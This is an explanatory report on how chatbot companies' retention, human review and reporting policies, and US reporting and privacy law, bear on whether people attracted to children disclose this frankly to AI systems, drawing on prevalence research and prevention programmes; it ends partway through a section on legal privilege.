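# Chatbot logging and reporting policies and the disclosure of sexual attraction to children

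## Attraction, disclosure and why candour matters

AI companies store the conversations people have with their chatbots, let staff read some of them, report some to the authorities and hand over others under warrant. Helplines that work to prevent child sexual abuse, by contrast, often let callers stay anonymous. The difference matters most for a small group of users, those who fear that they may sexually harm a child or view abuse images, or who have done so undetected and want to stop. Many of these at-risk users are sexually attracted to children, and some may tell a chatbot before they tell another person. It is unclear whether the companies' rules make them less candid, and whether children are safer or less safe as a result.

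Pedophilic attraction is sexual attraction to prepubescent children, and hebephilic attraction is sexual attraction to children going through puberty. Researchers usually distinguish the two by physical development, but *What do women with sexual interest in children tell us* gives rough ages of 10 or 11 and younger for pedophilic interest and 11 to 13 or 14 for hebephilic interest. Neither term implies that the person has acted on the attraction.

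Pedophilic disorder is a separate psychiatric term for a narrower group. *Distinguishing Pedohebephebophilic Actors and Non-Actors* (Chronos and Jahnke, 2025) summarises the criteria in the DSM-5, the American diagnostic manual. The person must be at least 16 and at least five years older than the child, and must either have acted on the attraction or suffer significant distress or difficulty because of it. The World Health Organization's ICD-11 has a similar test. Someone who has the attraction but has never acted on it and is not much troubled by it therefore has no disorder under either manual. Neither manual lists hebephilia as a diagnosis.

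Jahnke, Blagden and Hill (2022), in *Pedophile, Child Lover, or Minor-Attracted Person?*, point out that in everyday speech people use "pedophile" for anyone who has abused a child, although more than half of those who commit such offences are primarily attracted to adults.

### How common the attraction is

Dombert, Schmidt and colleagues (2016) surveyed 8,718 men in Germany online for *How common is males' self-reported sexual interest in prepubescent children?*. Of these men, 4.1% reported sexual fantasies about prepubescent children, 3.2% reported offences against such children, and only 0.1% reported a sexual preference for them.

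Ten years later Meißner, Schmidt and Banse (2026), in *Scoring Algorithms to Optimize Viewing Time Measures of Sexual Interest in Children*, went back to 8,554 men from the same survey. Besides answering questions, the men had rated pictures of fictitious adults and children in plain swimwear, from 1 (sexually unexciting) to 5 (sexually exciting). Software had timed each rating without their knowledge, because people tend to take longer over a picture they find attractive. The share of men with a sexual interest in children turned out to depend enormously on the yardstick:

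| What counts as interest | Share of the men |
|---|---|
| Fantasies and behaviour involving children outweigh those involving adults | 0.1% |
| Any sexual fantasy involving a child | 4.1% |
| Longer viewing times for children than for adults (two scoring methods) | 5.8% and 6.8% |
| A rating of 2 or more for at least one picture of a child | 24.7% |

The last row is weak evidence of anything like pedophilic attraction, since a single score of 2 out of 5 is enough to qualify. Viewing times can also mislead, because a man may look longer at the first picture of a child simply because it startled him. The 4.1% is easier to interpret, but it too includes both passing fantasies and lifelong preferences.

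Studies in other countries find rates of the same order of magnitude when they define pedophilic interest strictly. In a representative Czech sample of 10,044 people, cited by Chronos and Jahnke, 2.3% of men and 0.4% of women had pedophilic interests. Hebephilic interest was more common, at 16.8% of men and 1.4% of women. *Prevalence and correlates of individuals with sexual interest in children* (Savoie et al., 2021) reviewed 30 studies and found mean rates from 2% to 24%, but most of the studies were at high risk of bias. Without the weakest studies, the mean for interest in prepubescent children fell to 2.1%. A fair reading is that 2 to 4% of men have some pedophilic interest. A real preference for children is rarer. The 2015 review *The Neurobiology and Psychology of Pedophilia* put it at about 1%, ten times the German figure.

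All of these numbers are uncertain. The German researchers invited 17,917 men and got usable data from fewer than half, and nobody knows how the rest would have answered. Shame lowers the figures, but other factors may raise them. *Prioritizing Indecent Image Offenders* notes that surveys rarely ask whether the thoughts are persistent or intense, as a diagnosis requires, and that sex surveys may attract unusually open or curious people. According to *Exploring Patterns of Men's Self-Reported Sexual Behaviours, Feelings, and Interests Towards Children*, estimates also change with the wording of the questions and with assurances of anonymity, which would mean that prevalence figures partly reflect how candid respondents are.

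### Attraction is not offending

In the German data, 4.1% of men reported sexual fantasies about children. Fewer than half of these men (1.8% of the whole sample) also reported sexually abusing or harassing a child or using child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which is images, video or other material that shows the abuse or exploitation of children. Another 1.4% of the sample reported such behaviour without any fantasies. By their own account, about 44% of the men with fantasies had offended, compared with about 1.5% of the men without.

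That very large gap explains why prevention programmes take attraction so seriously. It is probably somewhat inflated, because a man willing to admit one shameful thing on a questionnaire is more likely to admit another. But attraction is still a poor indicator of offending. More than half of the men who reported the attraction reported no offence, and over two fifths of those who reported an offence did not report the attraction.

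*Differentiating Men With Sexual Interest in Children* (Woodlock, Whitten and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split among 4,918 men in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Of these men, 83.5% reported neither interest nor behaviour, 5.5% reported only interest, 6.4% only behaviour and 4.6% both. Its definitions are much broader, though. Interest meant attraction to someone aged 15 or younger, or a stated willingness to have sexual contact with a child if nobody would find out. Behaviour covered anyone under 18, which includes some relationships that were lawful where they happened. Some men in the behaviour-only group may have had a 17-year-old partner when they were young adults.

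The differences between people who have acted on their attraction and people who have not are harder to establish. Chronos and Jahnke pooled 34 studies and found, among other differences, that those who had acted scored lower on intelligence tests, were older and reported more stigma. They were also more likely to have been in therapy, but an offence is one of the most common reasons for entering treatment, so this does not show that therapy leads to offending. The studies measured people at a single point in time, so they cannot be used to determine which came first. The same problem affects any comparison between people who sought help and people who did not.

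### Why prevention depends on what people say

Perpetration prevention means working with people who may abuse a child, ideally before any offence, rather than teaching children to protect themselves or punishing offenders afterwards. Stephens, McPhail and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Feasibility Study of a Canadian Child Sexual Abuse Perpetration Prevention Program* that reaching people before they offend is feasible in principle, because sexual interest in children typically emerges in adolescence and the person knows about it early. In practice, the programmes also see people who are already offending and whom the police have not found.

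These people need different things. Someone who has never acted may mostly need help with depression, isolation and the fear of becoming an abuser, along with ways to manage arousal and avoid risky situations. Someone who views CSAM needs to stop, and the images show real children. *Prevent It!*, an eight-week online course for this group, covers risk management, sexual self-control and the beliefs people use to excuse viewing CSAM. Someone who lives with a child and feels close to acting urgently needs to keep away from that child. Stop It Now's *How to Ask for Help When You are Troubled by Your Thoughts*, a guide from an American prevention organisation, suggests telling another adult about the need to stay away from the child for now.

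A helper who hears only "I've been feeling low and I hate myself" cannot tell these cases apart. A prison psychologist has a conviction and a case file, but a prevention service usually has only the client's own account, and a chatbot has only what the user types. Many people attracted to children would start with the low mood anyway. Stephens and colleagues note that when researchers ask them what they want from treatment, they tend to put general mental health ahead of the risk of offending.

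The facts that most change the advice are often those most likely to trigger a report. Every Canadian province requires professionals to report suspected child abuse, including evidence that a child is at risk of it. Stephens and colleagues complain that the statutes define "at risk" poorly. When a client mentions only attraction, the therapist has to judge whether a child is at risk. If the client also mentions a stepdaughter at home, both the advice and the legal position may change.

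### Four kinds of privacy

People who worry about such consequences talk about "privacy", but the word covers four protections that can exist without one another.

A disclosure is anonymous if its recipient does not know, and cannot readily find out, who made it. Woodlock and colleagues promised their respondents anonymity and told them not to give identifying details, because a detail that pointed to a child at risk would have required the researchers to make a report.

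Confidentiality means that the listener may know who is speaking but promises not to pass on what they say, usually with exceptions. A therapist who sees a client by name every week offers confidentiality, but the exceptions can matter more than the promise. Stop It Now suggests that callers ask a prospective therapist what some of those exceptions are and when the therapist would feel bound to report.

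Privilege is a legal right to keep a communication out of evidence even when a court asks for it. For example, a court generally cannot make a defence lawyer repeat a client's account of what happened. A friend who promised to keep the same account secret has no such right.

Data security is meant to keep out people who are not authorised to see the data, such as hackers or employees with no reason to open the files. In the German survey, the researchers kept the answers on one server and the personal details needed to pay participants on another, so that a breach of one would not by itself link a participant's name to their answers. Security does not limit what the holder of the data may choose to disclose, so a company can guard its chat logs well and still send some of them to the police.

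### From a company's rule to a child's safety

The worry that logging and reporting deter at-risk users from speaking openly, and that children are harmed as a result, consists of five linked claims, each of which needs its own kind of evidence.

1. A company has a rule about what it keeps, reads and reports. Published policies and the law show what the rule is, though less about how staff apply it.
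2. The user believes something about the rule, rightly or wrongly. Surveys of users can test this. A rule that nobody has heard of cannot frighten anyone, and a generous promise that nobody believes cannot reassure them.
3. The belief changes what the user discloses. The best tests are experiments that vary the promise of privacy, and field studies of places where a reporting law changed. Asking people why they kept quiet is weaker evidence, but often the only kind from the people concerned.
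4. Disclosure changes the help the user receives. Here one has to compare the responses to vague and to frank accounts. If a chatbot gives the same helpline number to both, candour has gained the user nothing.
5. Help changes the harm done to children. Only outcome data can show this, from trials, long follow-ups or offence records, and the results for treatment so far are mixed.

The argument fails if any of its five premises is false. Even if all five are true, the effect can shrink at every step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of at-risk users believe a company reports mere attraction, that a tenth of those hold something back because of it, and that fuller help would have prevented an offence by a tenth of those who held back. The rule then makes the difference between offending and not offending for one at-risk user in 200. Whether that is a lot depends on how many at-risk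 users there are and on what else the rule achieves. A report can lead the police to a child who is being abused now, and that benefit does not depend on any of the five premises.

The third claim has the most rival explanations, because people attracted to children have many reasons for silence besides fear of a report. *The Treatment Needs and Experiences of Pedohebephiles* (Chronos, Jahnke and Blagden, 2024) reviewed 40 studies and found that the barriers people named most often were fear of exposure and fear of rejection. They also named fear of legal consequences, cost, distance and a shortage of competent therapists. The categories overlap, since a report to the police is a form of exposure, and a survey answer such as "I was afraid it would come out" does not show which the person had in mind. A stronger privacy promise will change little if shame is the main reason for silence. It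 will not change anything about treatment if there is no therapist within reach, though it might still affect what someone types to a chatbot. Some people are also not looking for help. In a 2019 survey that the review covers, 39.8% of respondents said they had not sought treatment because they did not feel distressed or in need of it.

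## What AI companies keep, read and report

AI companies publish many of their rules about what they keep, read and report, so the existence of such rules is the easiest link in this chain to check. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are fairly precise about how long they store a conversation but much vaguer about what would make them pass it on.

### What a message carries with it

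When someone types a message about their attraction to children into ChatGPT, OpenAI collects the text and any uploaded files, along with the name, contact details, date of birth and payment information on the account, according to its *US privacy policy* (version of 18 May 2026). The user's device also sends its IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection), the time of the request and technical details such as the operating system. OpenAI works out the user's rough location from the IP address. People who use ChatGPT without logging in give no account details, but their devices still send the technical data.

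The disclosure is therefore not anonymous. At most, the company is offering confidentiality with exceptions.

People outside OpenAI may also have access to a conversation. If the account belongs to an employer's business plan, the plan's administrators can open the conversation. If the user is a teenager with a linked parental account, the parents can receive an alert when OpenAI detects a serious safety concern. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) describes these alerts as a response to signs of serious self-harm and adds that parents cannot see the conversations by default. It is unclear whether a fear of harming another child would also trigger an alert. This matters because some of the people prevention programmes most want to reach are teenagers who still live with their parents.

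OpenAI's privacy policy does not cover what people type into apps that other companies build on its models, but OpenAI still monitors those apps for abuse. Under OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025), if an app's user tries to generate or upload CSAM, OpenAI notifies the developer and expects the developer to ban that user. *Build with child safety in mind*, OpenAI's guide for developers, recommends giving each user a stable identifier so that the developer can trace misuse to one person, and scrambling usernames and email addresses before sending them to OpenAI. Someone who confides in such an app is subject to both the developer's rules and OpenAI's, and may not know that OpenAI is involved.

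### How long the conversation lasts

The retention periods below come from OpenAI's privacy policy and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, a help page for Claude users on consumer plans. The last row excludes apparent CSAM, which US law requires both companies to report once they know of it.

| | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | Until the user deletes it | As long as "reasonably necessary", but the user can delete it at any time |
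| Deleted chat | Up to 30 days, with exceptions | Up to 30 days, with exceptions |
| Temporary or incognito chat | Up to 30 days, with exceptions | No separate period on the help page |
| Flagged chat | No stated limit for banned content or accounts | Up to 2 years for the chat, up to 7 years for its safety scores |
| Who may read it | Trained specialists, after software flags possible abuse | Approved reviewers, for example after a flag (stated for certain business customers) |
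| Other stated grounds for telling the authorities | Requests for CSAM; "imminent and credible risk" of violence; any violation, at OpenAI's discretion | A good-faith belief that it is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm |

A "temporary" chat doesn't appear in the user's chat history, but OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes, and longer if it has a safety or legal reason. When a user deletes a chat, it disappears from their account immediately, and OpenAI then has 30 days to erase its own copy. In its public response to The New York Times, which had demanded user data in a copyright lawsuit, OpenAI repeated that it can keep a deleted chat longer for legal or security reasons.

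Copies kept for training follow different rules. If a user lets OpenAI train its models on their chats, deleting a chat does not remove a copy that OpenAI has already separated from the account. Anthropic (2025) extended retention to five years for users who agree to training, and it keeps those copies in de-identified form. De-identification removes the link to an account, but a message that mentions the writer's job, town and partner's eight-year-old may be enough to identify them.

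The most important exception for at-risk users lets Anthropic keep a chat for up to two years if its automated systems flag it as a violation of the usage policy. As the help page is worded, the software's flag is enough, whether or not a person later agrees with it. Anthropic may keep the classification scores, which record how the software rated the chat, for up to seven years. In principle, a score that marks someone as a possible danger to children could therefore remain for five years after Anthropic has erased the chat that would show whether the score was fair.

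If OpenAI bans an account or a piece of content for breaking its rules, it may keep the data to protect its services from further abuse, and it gives no end date. It normally promises to remove a phone number 30 days after a user deletes an account, but that promise does not apply if OpenAI has disabled the account for a violation.

### Who reads it

OpenAI first screens content with software. Its classifiers, programs that sort content into categories, assess text, images and audio in real time. For uploaded files, the company also uses hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. Hash matching cannot flag a typed confession because there is no file to compare, so whether a person at OpenAI sees the confession depends on how a text classifier categorizes it.

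OpenAI released a new image classifier in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), the company estimated that it would flag 48% fewer uploaded images than the existing classifier while finding roughly as many abusive ones. Each flag would therefore be nearly twice as likely to be correct. At fal, one of the early partners, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM. At invideo AI, another partner, one in four flagged cases led to a ban.

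These figures do not measure how well software can tell a confession from a request. Text is harder to classify in one respect, because the same words can appear in either. OpenAI offers developers a moderation tool with a category for written sexual content involving people under 18. A frank account of a fantasy, or of something the user did years ago, might fall into that category even though the user is not asking for anything.

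A classifier can be right in most of the cases it flags and still send many disclosures to human reviewers. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people ask a chatbot for sexual content about a child, and 1,000 others disclose their attraction and ask for help. If the classifier flags 950 of the requests and 100 of the disclosures, about 90% of its flags are correct, but one in ten disclosures still goes to a human reviewer. The share of disclosures flagged is the figure that matters for the chilling effect, and neither OpenAI's image results nor its description of its text classifiers includes it.

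In child-safety cases, OpenAI's experts review a conversation only after a classifier has flagged possible abuse, and the company limits access to trained specialists on the responsible teams. Its privacy policy allows outside firms that provide "support and safety services" to handle personal data on OpenAI's instructions, so a reviewer may not be an OpenAI employee. Anthropic promises business customers of its most powerful models that, by default, none of its staff can read their retained conversations. A small set of approved reviewers can get access through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access.

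These measures protect users against idle curiosity. Human review also corrects the software's mistakes, which could otherwise get an innocent user banned or reported. But it means that a stranger at a technology company reads the message, and users who already fear exposure may find that more frightening than an automatic refusal.

### When a company acts

Most conversations never lead to any action. If a conversation is flagged, the company can do nothing, show a warning, suspend the account, ban the user, send a report to the CyberTipline or go directly to the police. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American non-profit, runs the CyberTipline, which collects reports of child sexual exploitation and makes them available to the police.

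Account bans are routine. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The company enforces many rules, including limits on where people may use Claude, so the total is weak evidence about child safety.

OpenAI's 2025 statement says that its child safety team reports all instances of CSAM, including uploads and requests, to NCMEC and immediately bans the accounts. This policy is based on the content, regardless of whether the user seems likely to touch a child. If there is evidence of ongoing abuse, staff investigate further and send NCMEC a supplementary report for priority handling.

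For violence, the test is how dangerous the user seems. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence that the company's threshold for telling the police is an "imminent and credible risk". OpenAI had recently loosened its criteria, because a user may be about to commit violence without discussing the target, means or timing in a chat. In June 2025, the company had banned the account of the person who later carried out the attack at Tumbler Ridge, but had not alerted the police. O'Leary writes that it would refer the account under the new criteria. The user could not have known when typing the conversation that the criteria would change. The letter does not mention child sexual abuse, and it is unclear whether OpenAI applies these criteria to it.

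Anthropic's wording is broader. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘You are never truly anonymous’* that the privacy policy in force since 10 September allows the company to share personal data with the police when it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to a person or to property. Child sexual abuse is serious harm, and the quoted clause does not require the harm to be imminent. Constantin also describes a referral in a case involving a threat to shoot at a sheriff's office. According to the investigators, Anthropic's system detected the statements and, because of their severity, passed them to a human review team, which contacted the police.

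OpenAI's privacy policy allows even broader sharing. The company may share a user's data with government authorities, industry peers or other third parties if it decides, "in our sole discretion", that the user has broken its terms, its policies or the law. It may also do so to detect or prevent illegal activity, or to protect the public. Sharing with industry peers is a realistic possibility because OpenAI has begun to take part in Lantern, a programme through which technology companies exchange signals about child sexual exploitation on their platforms.

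Clauses like these set out what a company may do. Companies write them broadly so that unforeseen cases do not put them in breach of their own policies, which makes the clauses poor evidence of what usually happens. OpenAI may in practice never report anyone for mentioning an attraction. But a cautious user has only the published policy to go on, which allows the company to do a great deal.

### The warnings of November 2026

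On 16 November 2026 OpenAI introduced milder responses. ChatGPT interrupts attempts to find abusive material with a warning that explains the consequences and points the user to help. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI also removes the flagged conversation and pauses access to ChatGPT for 24 hours, but keeps specialist support available during the pause. Repeated violations may lead to longer restrictions, and eventually to account closure or a report to the authorities.

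OpenAI designed the approach with advice from prevention specialists. The advisers included the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a British charity that works with people who have abused children or fear that they might, and Joel Scanlan of the University of Tasmania, who has evaluated a trial of deterrent messages. This choice suggests that OpenAI wants some of these users to get help.

The user loses a removed conversation, along with any useful advice it contained, but the company may still have a copy. OpenAI's privacy policy allows the company to keep banned content, with no stated limit.

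Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026) reports that prompts seeking material that sexualises children trigger the warning. Newsroom America refers to attempts to find abusive material. OpenAI's announcement, *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, presents the measures as a way to interrupt harmful behaviour. All three descriptions concern something the user is trying to do or obtain. A disclosure of attraction alone does not fit any of them, so on a plain reading it should not trigger a warning, a pause or any other response.

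That reading is probably right, but it depends on the software making the same distinction. A user may sincerely ask whether a certain kind of image is illegal, or want help writing down a troubling fantasy to show a therapist. Both messages use many of the same words as a request for CSAM.

The new steps also seem to conflict with the 2025 rule, under which a single request for CSAM led to an immediate ban and a report to NCMEC. OpenAI describes the November measures as building on its existing work to detect, block and report abuse, which suggests that the old rule still applies. But if OpenAI still banned every user after a first request, it would have no account left to pause for 24 hours. Most likely, the warnings apply to lesser violations, such as searches for abusive material or sexualised text, while attempts to make or upload CSAM still lead to a ban and a report. In that case,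 whether a user is paused for a day or reported to NCMEC depends on how OpenAI classifies the request, which the user cannot see.

### Four messages

A man might tell an OpenAI chatbot that he is attracted to children, has never acted on it and feels wretched. OpenAI prohibits using its services to exploit, endanger or sexualise anyone under 18, and his message does none of these things. He has not uploaded or requested anything, and no particular child appears to be in danger. OpenAI's stated rules on CSAM and violence do not call for a warning, a ban or a report in this case.

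The policies don't promise him safety, either. OpenAI's 2025 statement on child sexual exploitation does not mention people who disclose an attraction and want help with it. His position is weaker if he also describes his fantasies, perhaps to ask how to manage them, because OpenAI treats content that seems intended to fulfil sexual fantasies about minors as a violation. Software, and then perhaps a reviewer, would have to judge why he wrote the description.

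**Past viewing of CSAM and a wish to stop.** A woman writes that she has viewed abuse images and never wants to do so again. The reporting rule covers uploads and requests, so it does not cover her confession. But viewing CSAM is generally a crime, and the privacy policy lets OpenAI share data when it decides that a user has broken the law, or to detect illegal activity. The policy therefore allows OpenAI to report her, though the company has not said that it will. It has also not said whether it matters how recently she stopped or whether she still has the files, both of which a counsellor would want to know.

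If ChatGPT mistook her message for an attempt to find images, the November warning would at least direct her to the kind of specialist help she needs. But she would also lose the conversation and be locked out of ChatGPT for a day, and she might reasonably wonder whether she now had a first violation on her record.

**Fear of acting, with a child within reach.** A man writes that he is afraid he will abuse his partner's son, who is staying with him this weekend. This is the most urgent of the four messages, and the rules give the least guidance on it. OpenAI's threshold for violence might apply, if the company counts child sexual abuse as violence. O'Leary explains that OpenAI did not refer the account in 2025 because staff had found no credible and imminent *planning*. This man is not planning abuse and is asking for help to avoid it. But the newer criteria refer to *risk*, and his fear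 is evidence of risk.

OpenAI's guide for developers is more direct, advising them to contact the emergency services if they learn that a child faces immediate or imminent harm. But this advice is for other companies, and it seems to be mainly about child users, since the guide also recommends telling the child how to reach those services. OpenAI's clause on public safety and Anthropic's clause on serious harm would both permit a referral, but neither commits the company to making one.

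The man cannot tell whether asking for help will bring the police, and anyone who thinks they should come, for the boy's sake, cannot rely on it. As in therapy, the details that would be most helpful for him to share are also the most likely to prompt a report.

**A request for sexual content about a child.** The last user asks ChatGPT for a sexual story about a child. The request is forbidden and OpenAI trains its models to refuse it, but what happens to the user is uncertain. In one passage of the 2025 statement, OpenAI promises to ban and report to NCMEC anyone who tries to generate CSAM or "child sexual exploitation material", which it does not define. In another passage, on fictional stories and roleplay, it promises a ban but a report only when apparent CSAM is involved. Under the measures of November 2026, the user might receive a warning and a 24-hour pause for the same request. The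 outcome would be much less uncertain for a user who asked for a sexual image of a child or uploaded one.

Companies have some good reasons to keep their reporting thresholds imprecise. People express danger in too many ways for a checklist, as OpenAI found when its criteria for violence proved too narrow. A precise threshold would also show someone who means to abuse a child how much they could say without being reported. These reasons are strongest for messages about plans, access and particular children, and weak for someone who discloses only an attraction. A company could promise not to report attraction alone while keeping its discretion over everything else, and the promise would help an abuser very little.

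Newsroom America reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have jointly commissioned the Tech Coalition, an industry body for child safety, to advise on how to respond when people disclose child sexual exploitation and abuse to AI systems. That could mean disclosures by victims, abusers or people who fear becoming abusers. Guidance written for victims would change nothing for these four users.

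## What the law requires, permits and leaves unprotected

US federal law limits the discretion that OpenAI and Anthropic claim in their policies. It requires companies to report certain sexual offences against children, and restricts what else they may tell the government unless an exception applies or investigators obtain a legal order.

### The duty to report

Section 2258A of title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Reporting requirements of providers*, requires a provider to send a report to the CyberTipline as soon as reasonably possible after it gains "actual knowledge" of facts that point to an apparent violation of certain federal criminal laws. Most of the crimes covered involve CSAM, which the statute calls child pornography, and they include making, sharing and possessing it. The *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024), or REPORT Act, added two crimes that need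 not involve images: sex trafficking of a minor and enticing a minor into illegal sexual activity, for example over the internet.

The penalties encourage companies to report when in doubt. A provider with at least 100 million monthly users faces a fine of up to $850,000 for a first knowing and wilful failure to report, and up to $1 million for later ones. Before the REPORT Act, the maximums were $150,000 and $300,000. But a provider that reports an innocent person is largely immune from lawsuits over the report. In the 2022 edition of the U.S. Code, this immunity has exceptions for intentional or reckless misconduct.

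The provider decides how much to include in a report, and may send the user's IP address, location and complete communication. NCMEC must then make the report available to law enforcement. The provider must preserve the contents for a year, up from 90 days before the REPORT Act, and may keep them longer to combat child exploitation.

Section 2258A does not require a provider to monitor its users or scan their messages. The duty to report begins only when the provider knows of an apparent crime, so a company that never looked would rarely have to report one. OpenAI chooses to screen conversations, so it learns of many more apparent crimes that it must report.

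### Which confessions trigger a report

Every crime on the federal list consists of doing something or attempting it. A user who writes that he is attracted to children and has never acted on it has given the company no facts that point to any of these crimes. Section 2258A also lets providers report violations that "may be planned or imminent", but only if they involve CSAM, and stating an attraction does not indicate a plan. A statement of attraction alone therefore falls outside both the mandatory and the optional reporting provisions.

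The reporting duty is less clear when a user confesses to past viewing. Possessing CSAM, or knowingly accessing it in order to view it, is a federal crime, and the reporting duty is not limited to material on the provider's own service. A woman who writes that she downloaded abuse images last month may have given the company knowledge of an apparent violation. If so, the law requires a report, even though OpenAI's published rule mentions only uploads and requests. A vaguer message, such as "I've looked at things I shouldn't have", probably does not trigger the duty, though the statute does not define how specific a confession must be.

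Human review of a message may also create a legal duty to report, because a company can hardly deny that it "knows" about a plain confession once a reviewer has read it. A classifier's score is weak evidence of such knowledge.

Section 2258A does not apply to the man who only fears he will abuse his partner's son this weekend. Sexual abuse inside a home is usually a state crime, and it is not on the federal list unless it also involves something like filming, trafficking or online enticement. The company could report him under the section if he were planning to film the abuse.

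Written stories are mostly outside the duty too, because the federal definition of child pornography covers only visual material. That may be why OpenAI promises to report fictional roleplay only when it involves apparent CSAM. But asking a chatbot for a sexual image of a child can be a crime even if the chatbot refuses, because the request can count as an attempt to produce CSAM. OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) urges states to make this explicit in their laws, so that prosecutors can still charge someone whose prompt the safeguards blocked.

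### Whether chatbot companies are covered

The duty applies only to "providers", a term that the U.S. Code's *Definitions* section limits to two kinds of service. An electronic communication service lets people send or receive electronic messages. A remote computing service offers computer storage or processing to the public over a network. Congress created these categories in 1986, but the second fits chatbots well, since a user sends text to the company's computers for processing.

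Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that AI companies belong to at least one category and perhaps both. Courts have treated the data that passes between a visitor and a website as electronic communications for over 20 years, even though only a computer is at the other end. The lawyers on a panel summarised in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines New Terrain* agreed that many chatbots are probably covered. OpenAI appears to accept this, at least when it helps the company. According to Lee (2026), in *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private*, OpenAI relied on the same 1986 law when it asked a court to keep the Tumbler Ridge attacker's chats sealed.

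The Stored Communications Act should also give users of covered services some privacy, because it generally forbids providers to disclose the contents of communications. But for remote computing services, the ban in the U.S. Code (2010) applies only if the provider has no authority to access the contents for purposes other than storage and processing. A company that trains its models on users' chats may not meet that condition. The reporting duty has no such condition, so unless the company also counts as an electronic communication service, it could in principle have to report its users without having to keep their other conversations confidential.

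### What a company may volunteer

Where the ban applies, it has exceptions. A provider may send conversations to NCMEC with a CyberTipline report. It may also disclose them to the authorities if it believes in good faith that an emergency "involving danger of death or serious physical injury" requires disclosure without delay. Congress has relaxed this test. The provider's belief once had to be reasonable and the danger immediate, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code.

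This exception is the most likely legal basis for telling the police about the man and his partner's son. It fits the case imperfectly, because sexual abuse can do grave harm without serious physical injury, but a company acting in good faith would probably be legally safe. The exception permits a report but does not require one. It does not cover reporting someone who reveals an attraction but poses no danger to anyone.

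Consent is another exception, and a company might avoid the ban altogether by relying on it. In a privacy suit described in MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026), OpenAI argued that the plaintiff had agreed to terms under which it might disclose her prompts to third parties. If courts broadly accept such arguments, the Act's protection will depend mostly on what companies write in their policies.

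### What the government can demand

Investigators can identify the person behind an account with a subpoena, which usually doesn't need a judge's approval in advance. They can use it to obtain the user's name, address, session times, network address and means of payment.

The conversations themselves have stronger protection. The Stored Communications Act requires a warrant for recent messages held by an electronic communication service, but it lets investigators obtain messages more than 180 days old with a subpoena or a lesser court order if they notify the user. Pfefferkorn explains, however, that OpenAI insists on a warrant or its equivalent for all content, which has been standard among technology companies since a 2010 appeals court decision on email. OpenAI's law enforcement policy (2025) makes an exception for emergencies. The policy of xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, is less clear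 because it lists subpoenas, court orders and warrants together.

To get a warrant, investigators must show probable cause to believe they will find evidence of a crime. Attraction to children is not a crime, so a confession of it should not be enough by itself. But if the police suspect the person of an offence for other reasons, a warrant could cover conversations from years before, and prosecutors might use them as evidence of motive. Investigators can also require a provider to preserve an account's records for 90 days, renewable for another 90, while they apply for the warrant.

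The first publicly known federal warrant for ChatGPT user data came from a child exploitation case in Maine. Winston & Strawn's *Damien Diggs Discusses Use of Generative AI Chats as Digital Evidence* (2025) identifies the case as *U.S. v. Hoehner*. *DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data In First Known Warrant* (Brewster, 2025) reported the warrant after the court unsealed it in October 2025. Homeland Security investigators were trying to identify the administrator of several dark-web sites that hosted CSAM. The administrator told an undercover agent that he used ChatGPT, and described some of his prompts and the replies. Gizmodo noted that the prompts seemed unrelated to the alleged crimes.

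Pfefferkorn (2025) reports in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* that investigators then asked OpenAI for information on whoever had entered those prompts, including names, addresses, payment data and details of the person's other conversations. OpenAI complied by sending a spreadsheet, whose contents are not public. Pfefferkorn considers the warrant properly narrow, because the investigators already had strong evidence against one person and the exchanges were distinctive enough to identify his account. He had not gone to ChatGPT for help with his attraction, so the case provides little evidence about how people who do are treated.

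Pfefferkorn worries more about a warrant for every user who typed a certain kind of prompt. Police have used such "reverse" warrants to obtain Google searches and location records, and a similar demand for everyone who asked ChatGPT about attraction to children would include people not suspected of any crime. OpenAI's policy requires requests to identify the account unambiguously, which should rule out such demands if the company follows it. Government requests to OpenAI were still rare when she wrote, with 71 in the second half of 2024, about twice as many as in the first half.

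### Deleted chats and the New York Times case

Private lawsuits can also affect how long companies keep conversations. On 13 May 2025, a magistrate judge in The New York Times's copyright lawsuit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise delete. The order covered chats from ordinary consumer accounts, including chats that users had deleted. OpenAI's obligation to preserve new conversations ended in late September 2025.

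A court can override a company's promise about how long it keeps chats. Someone who told ChatGPT about an attraction to children in June 2025 and deleted the chat that night would probably not have known that OpenAI had to keep a copy because of a dispute over newspaper articles. The order did not require OpenAI to send anyone's conversations to the police.

Courts may also make conversations public. Lee reports that in the Tumbler Ridge litigation, a US federal judge ordered the release of the attacker's ChatGPT logs with narrow redactions. The attacker was dead and the public interest was unusually strong, so an ordinary user's confession would be much less likely to become public this way. More routine uses are also beginning to appear. *Your AI chats could be used in court* (Bradbury, 2026) cites a Washington Post count of 12 legal cases that had used chat histories.

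### No privilege for the chatbot

So far, American courts have considered privilege for AI chats mainly in cases where people used chatbots for legal work. The leading decision against privilege is Rakoff (2026), in *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*. Heppner, an executive charged with fraud, had used Claude to work out his defence after learning that he was under investigation. The FBI found about 31 documents recording these exchanges when it searched his home.

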